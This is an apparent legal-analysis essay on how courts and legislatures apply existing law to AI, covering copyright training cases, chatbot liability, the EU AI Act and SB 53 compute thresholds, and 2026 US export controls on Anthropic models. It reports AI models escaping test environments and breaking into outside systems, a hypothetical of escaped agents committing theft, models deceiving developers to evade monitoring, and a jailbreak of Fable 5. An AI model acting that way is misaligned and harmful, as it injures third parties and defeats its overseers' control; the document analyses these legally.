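The first federal appeals ruling on AI training came on September 29, 2026, in the case of Ross, the search-engine company whose case the authors had cited to Alsup. Ross had trained its system on about 25,000 memos that a contractor wrote using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors add to court decisions on Westlaw. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states, ruled against Ross. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that the judges found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross wanted to replace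 Westlaw and could have trained on freely available court opinions instead.

The ruling is little help in deciding the chatbot cases. The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* adds that they expressly distinguished Ross's system from models that generate new text.

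The Third Circuit seems to contradict both California judges on lost licensing fees. It counted the loss of a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data, while Alsup and Chhabria had refused to count such losses. The positions may be compatible, because Chhabria objected that the argument is circular when the use is transformative, and the Third Circuit thought Ross's use was hardly transformative. Chhabria reasoned that every defendant could have paid for a licence, so every plaintiff would win. Still, the two lines of reasoning would support opposite results for a model that both answers questions and competes with the reference books it was trained on.

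California is in the Ninth Circuit. In June 2026, the thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal early, citing the divergent rulings (Eslinger, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, 2026). Meta replied that the question was not novel enough to justify an early appeal (Weld, *Meta Fights Authors' Bid For Quick Appeal In AI Training Case*, 2026). On July 8, the judge told the authors to wait until the issue could be appealed along with other cases in a "tidy package" (Weld, *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'*, 2026).

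### Product, speech or agent

Judges in copyright cases at least agreed on which field of law and which test applied, but in other areas they have had to decide what kind of thing an AI system is.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it, claiming among other things that the app was a defective product. The defendants replied that the chatbot's words were speech, comparable to video games and other media that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

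Precedents can support either answer to whether a companion chatbot is a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart like a compass. A companion chatbot consists of words, like the encyclopedia, but people also use it as a device, like the charts.

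Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead in May 2025. She held that the defendants had to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, not just list other media that enjoy protection. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that such words are speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction may be hard to apply, since designing a chatbot largely consists of shaping what it will say.

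Whether a court treats an AI's output as a product or as protected speech matters a great deal. The maker of a defective product, or the supplier of a component, can be liable without proof of carelessness. (How courts test for a defect is discussed later, with liability law.) If the output is protected speech, the claim will usually fail unless the words fall into a narrow exception such as incitement. In 1988, a California court relied on this protection to dismiss a suit brought after a 19-year-old shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne. The label would also affect legislatures, because a law on what chatbots may tell children would face a much stricter constitutional test if it restricted speech.

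Google was also a defendant in Starbuck's libel case. His claim depends on treating the model's sentences as statements that Google published, whereas Garcia's was stronger if the output was part of a product. Kaminski and Jones would expect this difference, since they think each field of law will interpret the machine in its own way, but the company has to build one chatbot for all of those fields.

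The label "agent" raises a different problem. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after applying. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Federal employment law applies to employers, employment agencies and an employer's agents, and Workday said it was none of these.

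In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But she allowed the claim that it was an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed over a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject, and that Workday's software took part in that decision instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. Lin thought a spreadsheet would be different, because an employer who uses one to sort applicants still makes the decision. She warned that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could "gut" the discrimination laws.

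If Workday is an agent rather than only a toolmaker, Mobley can sue the company whose software all the employers used. Otherwise, he has to sue each employer separately and show what its settings did. In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

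The agent in Lin's ruling is the company Workday, not its software. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most of the law on delegation presumes that both sides are legally recognised actors. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that courts and legislatures classify AI as an object wherever they have ruled on the matter. Lin's analogy works because there is a company behind the software. It would help less with an AI agent that someone downloads and runs without a vendor.

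Conway and Lin both ruled at the same early stage as the Delaware court in Starbuck's case, so neither made a final decision on what the software was.

### What precedent needs

Judges can correct a bad analogy, but several conditions have to hold first. Many people have to bring similar disputes, and enough of them have to refuse to settle for judges to decide the cases. Some losers have to appeal, so that one court can choose between the competing principles. The thing in dispute also has to stay similar enough for the answer to be useful when it arrives. New York met all of these conditions between Thomas v. Winchester (1852), which involved a mislabeled jar of poison, and MacPherson v. Buick (1916), which involved a defective car.

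Settlements reduce the supply of appellate rulings. After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic was due to face trial in December 2025 over the pirated library. A jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 per work if it found the copying deliberate, and the class covered about 480,000 works, so the maximum was over $70 billion. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work. Both sides had good reasons to settle, but the agreement meant that the Ninth Circuit would not review Alsup's rulings in that case, on piracy or on training.

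Garcia's Florida case also ended in a settlement. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, so the settlement gave later negotiators almost no guidance, unlike Anthropic's, which gave them a public price per book. No appeals court considered whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech.

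Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that a settlement may bring peace between the parties while depriving everyone else of a ruling. The missing rulings tend to be in the cases defendants most fear losing, because defendants pay most to settle those. Of the two California copyright cases, the one that could have cost the company billions has settled. In the other, the authors are still waiting to appeal, and the judge found their evidence inadequate. Chhabria's plan to send several cases to the appeals court together may partly correct for this.

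The other interruption comes from changes in the models. Alsup noted that Anthropic had released seven further versions of Claude since March 2023, about one every four months. His ruling rested on the plaintiffs' concession that filters kept copied text from reaching users, and he said they could bring a different case if that changed. Chhabria's order depends even more on one product. The experts could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, and Meta's evidence on sales covered a short period after the release of Llama 3 in April 2024. His theory of market dilution depends on whether a model can write a saleable book, and the answer changes each year.

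Ross is the extreme case. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and Ross closed its service in January 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. By the time the appeals court ruled, Ross's search engine had been gone for more than five years, and the judges had to explain that their decision did not cover the kind of AI most people now use.

### Is disagreement how the common law learns?

Many lawyers would see nothing wrong with these conflicting answers. Trial judges try out different answers and publish their reasons, and appeals courts choose among them once the arguments are clear. The US Supreme Court often waits for the appeals courts to disagree before it takes a case. Early agreement can be worse than conflict. The English judges in Winterbottom v. Wright were unanimous, and New York did not abandon their rule until MacPherson v. Buick.

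The copyright cases support this reply. Chhabria found the weak point in Alsup's analogy within two days, and the next plaintiffs can use his list of unanswered questions to decide what evidence to collect. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Law360 that Alsup's opinion was a "roadmap" for other judges and for AI companies. A single national rule in 2023 would have come before anyone had presented evidence about market dilution to a court.

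The reply holds up better against some features of transformative AI than others, and best against the involvement of non-human actors. Courts took a long time to work out when a company is liable for what its employees do, and they could presumably do the same for software, one case at a time, starting with rulings like Lin's.

Speed is a more damaging problem. The legal process can handle either slow courts or fast-changing products, but the combination means appeals courts keep ruling on systems that nobody uses any more. This matters less when a ruling's principle doesn't depend on what the model can do. Judge Alsup's view of competition would apply to any future version of Claude, whereas Judge Chhabria's needs new evidence for each generation of models.

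The breadth of AI also weakens the reply that appeals will resolve conflicting precedents, because an appeal settles a conflict within one field of law. If one appeals court decides that chatbot output is a product under liability law and another decides that it is speech under the Constitution, there may be no conflict for a higher court to resolve, even though the developer has two sets of duties. The overlap between copyright and privacy law has caused this kind of problem, which a later section discusses.

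The reply fails altogether in some cases of irreversible harm, because courts learn from injuries that have already happened. In copyright this is mostly tolerable, since $3,000 a book is real compensation, although it would not bring back the novelist who gave up because nobody could find her first book among the AI-written ones. The death of Garcia's son is a much harder example, and it is terrible for a rule to improve through deaths like his. If a harm can happen only once, courts will have no second case in which to apply what they learned.

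## What happens when AI does not fit the terms of a statute?

A legislature, unlike a court, can act before anybody is hurt, which is a large advantage when the harm can happen only once. But legislators have to describe the danger in advance, and courts will apply the statute as written.

In 1919 the US Congress made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across a state line. The law covered cars, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". A jury convicted William McBoyle under this law of transporting a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1931. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that in everyday speech "vehicle" calls up "the picture of a thing moving on land". Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

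### How courts read a statute

Judges begin with the text and give a word its ordinary meaning unless the statute defines it. They also look at context, meaning the neighbouring words and the rest of the statute. In McBoyle's case, the neighbouring words all referred to road vehicles. Many judges then consider purpose, the problem the legislature wanted to solve, and use committee reports and abandoned drafts as evidence of it. The current US Supreme Court gives the text most weight and distrusts that kind of evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which is the final authority on EU law, weighs wording, context and objectives together and relies on purpose more readily.

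A word in a statute can cover something new, but only if it fits what the word meant when the statute was enacted. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that stock options were not "money" under a 1937 railway tax law, because "every statute's meaning is fixed at the time of enactment", even if changes in the world bring new applications.

Judges have some room to interpret an undefined word such as "vehicle", but less when the statute defines it. Legislators base a definition on the features that marked the problem when they voted, such as a number, a type of event or a state of mind. Courts keep applying that definition even after those features no longer match the problem.

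A statute can cover too little or too much. The 1919 law covered too little, because it left out stealing an aeroplane, which is at least as bad as stealing a car. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covered too much when prosecutors could use it against an employee who checked personal email. Excess is easier to deal with, because prosecutors can leave harmless cases alone and courts can read the words narrowly, as the Supreme Court eventually did with that Act. Courts can't fill a gap as easily, because a judge who punishes conduct that the words do not cover is making law.

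### A number in place of a danger

Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento wanted to single out the most capable AI models, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so they used the amount of computing that goes into training as a substitute. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it has them once training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

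California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher. The enacted text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish a report on each one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

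The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but did not change this figure, as shown by the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments also did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026). If a model needed 10^25 operations when the Act entered into force in August 2024, a developer could match it two years later with a ninth of the computing at the slow rate (about 1.1 × 10^24 operations) or 1/3,600 at the fast rate (about 2.8 × 10^21). The fast-rate figure is below even the 10^23 operations at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat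 a model as "general-purpose". In both cases, the presumption no longer covers a model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2024.

Legal thresholds based on training compute can also miss capability gained from computing done after training. A model that works longer on each question, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can make up for a smaller training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train into a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 training operations if the model does more work when it answers. None of the threshold laws it surveys imposes duties based on this later computing. Regulators also depend on companies' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it examines has an independent technical means of checking those figures, or of detecting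 a developer who stays under the threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold also covers too much. As of July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) identified one model on the EU market whose developer had reported passing it, plus a few that had probably done so. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, most of which will be far from the frontier by then.

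France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold and spare their own companies the paperwork, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), while *The Closing Window* argues that thresholds must come down. Both positions make sense because they use the threshold to measure different things. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, and 10^25 is now too low to identify which models are at the frontier. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out. As a measure of danger, 10^25 is too high, and it becomes less accurate every year.

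In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models developed by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Fifty people, one incident

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines by three requirements that must all be met. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident". And the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

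Whether the statute applies can depend on what counts as one incident. Suppose AI agents escape their developer's control and steal $40 each from 30 million people over a year. The loss is $1.2 billion, and theft is on the statute's list. A prosecutor could argue that the escape was a single incident, while the developer could argue that each theft was a separate one.

An earlier draft of the bill would have made this much easier. It covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The enacted text keeps only "a single incident". A court that looks at drafting history could well infer that legislators meant to exclude a long series of thefts. But the enacted text is broader in another respect, because it sets the human toll at 50 people instead of the draft's 100.

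Other slow harms fail more than one part of the test. If companion chatbots contributed to 60 suicides over three years, in 60 separate conversations, the number of deaths would be high enough, but there would be no single incident and probably none of the listed conduct. If AI pushed down wages across a whole state, the loss would be hard even to describe as damage to property. The definition does not cover systemic change, which is spread across many sectors and people without one central event.

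Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law is drafted this way partly for a practical reason, because these deadlines require an event that happened on a particular day, and a labour market declines gradually. SB 53 also requires reports on one kind of event that need not injure anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers need not report this if it happened during a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

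The EU's definition is broader. A "systemic risk" under the AI Act can include foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It requires neither a minimum number of deaths nor a single event, so a developer has to consider gradual harm when it assesses its model. But its duty to report depends on a "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to property or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A harm that builds up slowly may therefore appear in a risk assessment but never be reported as an incident.

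### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before their developer places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act regulates. The drafters seem to have assumed that a system stays in the laboratory until its developer decides to take it out.

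In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. In neither case had anyone decided to let the models act outside the test. By then, legislators had finished the Omnibus, whose text is dated July 8, and had left the exemption unchanged.

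The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An escape does not meet this definition because nobody planned it. The definition of placing on the market does not fit naturally either. It refers to the first "supply" of a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that breaks into somebody's server has not been supplied to them in any ordinary sense.

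One of the Commission's two other arguments relies on its own guidelines, which read "placing on the market" broadly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the phrase can include using a model internally if the use is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. Commission officials told MLex (2026) that internal use like OpenAI's and Anthropic's might qualify, and that they would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a security exercise in a closed environment does not closely resemble a process essential to a service.

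The better argument that the AI Act applies before release comes from context. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of the model, as well as from its release and use. Under Article 52, they must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. The guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, date a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run". These provisions would achieve little if developers had no duties until release. A company can answer that they apply only to models on their way to market, so a model it never means to sell is exempt. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives that answer some support, because it excludes models used for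 research or prototyping before release.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official offered a compromise in October. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would become applicable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. This would let the Commission act after an escape, but it is poorly suited to preventing one, because the duty to contain the model would begin only after containment had failed.

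The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On November 6 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies answered on November 24.

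On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would depend on the wording of Article 55.

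Lawyers also disagree about what the Commission could do if it won. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex that the Commission's AI Office cannot restrict models' access to the European market and can at most impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists restricting access among the new powers. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

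### A break-in that nobody chose

American prosecutors would look first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its best-known offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. Another provision punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program or command and so "intentionally causes damage". The Act also punishes reckless damage, but only when it follows intentional unauthorized access.

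The 1984 version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act required only that a person act "knowingly". In 1986 Congress deliberately changed this to "intentionally" for the offence of obtaining information. A Senate committee explained that it wanted to reach people with "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization", not someone who opens the wrong file by accident.

The nearest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in November 1988 released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Morris wanted it to spread quietly, but a design mistake made it multiply so fast that computers across the country crashed. He argued that he had never meant to do damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the law at the time required intent to get into the computers but not intent to harm them.

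Morris wrote the worm to enter computers he had no right to use. The staff running Anthropic's security test intended Claude to break into computers, but only simulated ones. A testing partner had set up the environment wrongly, which gave Claude real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. If the intent has to extend to the lack of permission, as the Senate committee's explanation suggests, no human had that intent.

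The Act requires intent to gain access, which is hard to establish when an AI agent escapes during an exercise. A company's intent is that of the people who act for it. The Act's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies and any "legal or other entity", but courts have so far treated AI systems as objects. A jury may be less forgiving if a company has watched its agents escape twice and runs the same exercise again without changes. Even then, knowing that an agent might gain access is usually recklessness, which does not meet the Act's intent requirement.

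The victim of such a break-in has the same difficulty proving the required state of mind, because the Act lets people sue for their losses only over a violation. People also cannot sue under the Act for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a company whose servers an AI agent has damaged would have to bring a negligence claim under state law.

This result is defensible. Criminal law normally keeps its heaviest penalties for people who meant to do wrong, and prison is a poor response to a badly configured test. Congress could close the gap by making reckless access a crime, but that would also expose security researchers to prosecution if their tools accidentally scanned the wrong network. The law would again be too broad, five years after the Supreme Court narrowed it.

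SB 53's wording avoids part of the problem. It covers a cyberattack by a model whether or not anyone intended it. For murder, assault, extortion and theft, the test is whether the conduct would have been a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This test works reasonably well for physical acts, but murder and theft also depend on what the person was thinking. A court would have to imagine a human who did what the model did, then decide what that human was thinking.

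### What flexibility costs

Dickinson warned that laws written for one technology become "bespoke but brittle rules". If a statute covers only models trained with at least 10^25 operations, no theory of interpretation can extend it to a model trained with 10^24, whatever the law's purpose. A broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care with any model that could cause mass casualties, would have no such cutoff.

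Standards make it harder for developers to know in advance whether a law applies to them. A company can estimate its training computation before it starts, but it finds out what the model can do only after training. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A numerical threshold does well on the first two criteria, while a standard does badly on all three. In US criminal law, a very vague standard may also be unconstitutional.

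The AI Act combines a numerical threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, with a standard. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that is as capable as the leading ones. This solves much of the problem of an outdated threshold, provided that the Commission notices small, efficient models that are this capable. But developers below the threshold can't rely on the number alone to rule out designation.

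Legislators can also let an agency change the number. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date or formula. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. California delegates less, since only its legislature can act on the recommendations that its Department of Technology must begin making by January 1, 2027.

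An automatic formula would remove the delay, and companies could plan around it, but the right rate is hard to choose. If legislators had lowered the threshold by a factor of three each year when the correct factor was 60, it would have been 400 times too high after two years. A discretionary power to change the threshold avoids that mistake, but a company that starts a long training run below the threshold may be above it by the end, and lobbyists have a reason to press the agency every year.

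Codes of practice set out details in a form that is easier to revise than a statute. The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a code drawn up with industry, academics and civil society explains how to meet them. Developers who follow the code can use it to show that they comply. Those who refuse, as Meta did, must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Since the July amendments, the Commission itself assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations, after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of national representatives. Companies that sign get a fairly clear list of things to do, but they help to write it, and it can change without a parliamentary vote.

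SB 53 goes further by having each large developer write its own plan, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic. The developer must follow the plan it publishes. It knows exactly what its plan requires, but the public gets different thresholds for each developer, and a developer can change its thresholds if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

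None of these devices changes who or what a law covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's code, but a code cannot bring testing within the Act if Article 2(8) excludes it. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding ruling on whether it does, and only when a case comes before it. The most likely case is an appeal by OpenAI or Anthropic against a Commission fine, but the Commission has not yet opened proceedings to impose one.

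## How far can governments stretch existing statutes to control frontier AI?

The European Commission has a statute about frontier models but is unsure whether the statute covers a model that escapes during testing. The US government has no comparable federal statute. When its officials decided in June 2026 that two of Anthropic's models were a security risk, they used a 2018 export law. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

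### How agencies update an old law

Legislatures rarely amend a statute when technology changes. More often, the agency that enforces the statute decides that its existing powers cover the new technology. In 2024, for instance, the Federal Trade Commission used a 1938 ban on deceptive business practices against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the company settled.

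Agencies have more difficulty relying on existing statutes when the power they claim is very large. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that "air pollutant" in the 1970 Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used another part of the Act to move electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Act required the agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". Until then the EPA had nearly always taken this to mean equipment or methods that made an individual plant cleaner.

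The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), applying what it called the major questions doctrine. A court using the doctrine asks two questions in order.

1. Is the case extraordinary? Signs of this are huge economic or political stakes, an old statute in which the agency had never before found such a power, and a history of Congress declining to grant it.
2. If so, did Congress clearly authorise the agency to act? A plausible reading of the text is no longer enough.

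Two years later, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Court further weakened agencies by overruling Chevron. Under that 1984 precedent, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's long-held view persuasive. Congress can also still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to impose "appropriate" limits.

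Presidents have generally had more freedom in foreign affairs, but Learning Resources v. Trump, decided in February 2026, reduced that freedom. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most countries under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court ruled six to three that this power does not include tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and the dissenters argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. A lawyer challenging an export control would therefore be unwise to rely only on the doctrine.

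### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little interest in regulating the industry.

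Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving it to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

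The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software flaws. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's handling of the issue (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

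In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and complained that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government disclosed no specific threat that would contradict it.

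On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and they became available again on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

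OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news". The administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for the full launch on July 8, in the words of an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

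### Is using a model an export?

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, years before companies sold access to chatbots like Claude, but the Act requires the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", such as informing a company that it needs a licence. When Commerce first asked the public which technologies might qualify, in November 2018, its list of candidates included AI.

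The form of Lutnick's letter was therefore fairly ordinary. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce regularly sends such "is informed" letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, and one that covered every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

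It is harder to say what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the legal framework was "facially plausible" but distinguishes three things that Commerce might claim to control:

- **The weights**, the billions of numbers that make up a model. They fit the regulations best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude, so this reading covers only foreign employees who handle them.
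- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for building a hacking tool. That would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.
- **Access to the running model.** This reading covers all foreign users, but export controls have not traditionally applied to software that people use over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law fell short.

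Anthropic shut down the models because it assumed the letter covered access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that assumption hard to defend. Inside the United States, the regulations apply when somebody "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. Commerce explained in 2016 that merely being able to see a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code.

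Commerce could reply that a competitor with access to a model can copy much of its ability through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations already allow a similar risk. Giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of effort.

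The authorities Lutnick cited also did not fit the letter well. One regulation concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to Canadian civilians as well as Russian spies. The provision on emerging technologies covers those that officials have identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic controls and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce might say that it had identified the technology earlier, or that the military-intelligence regulation was enough by itself.

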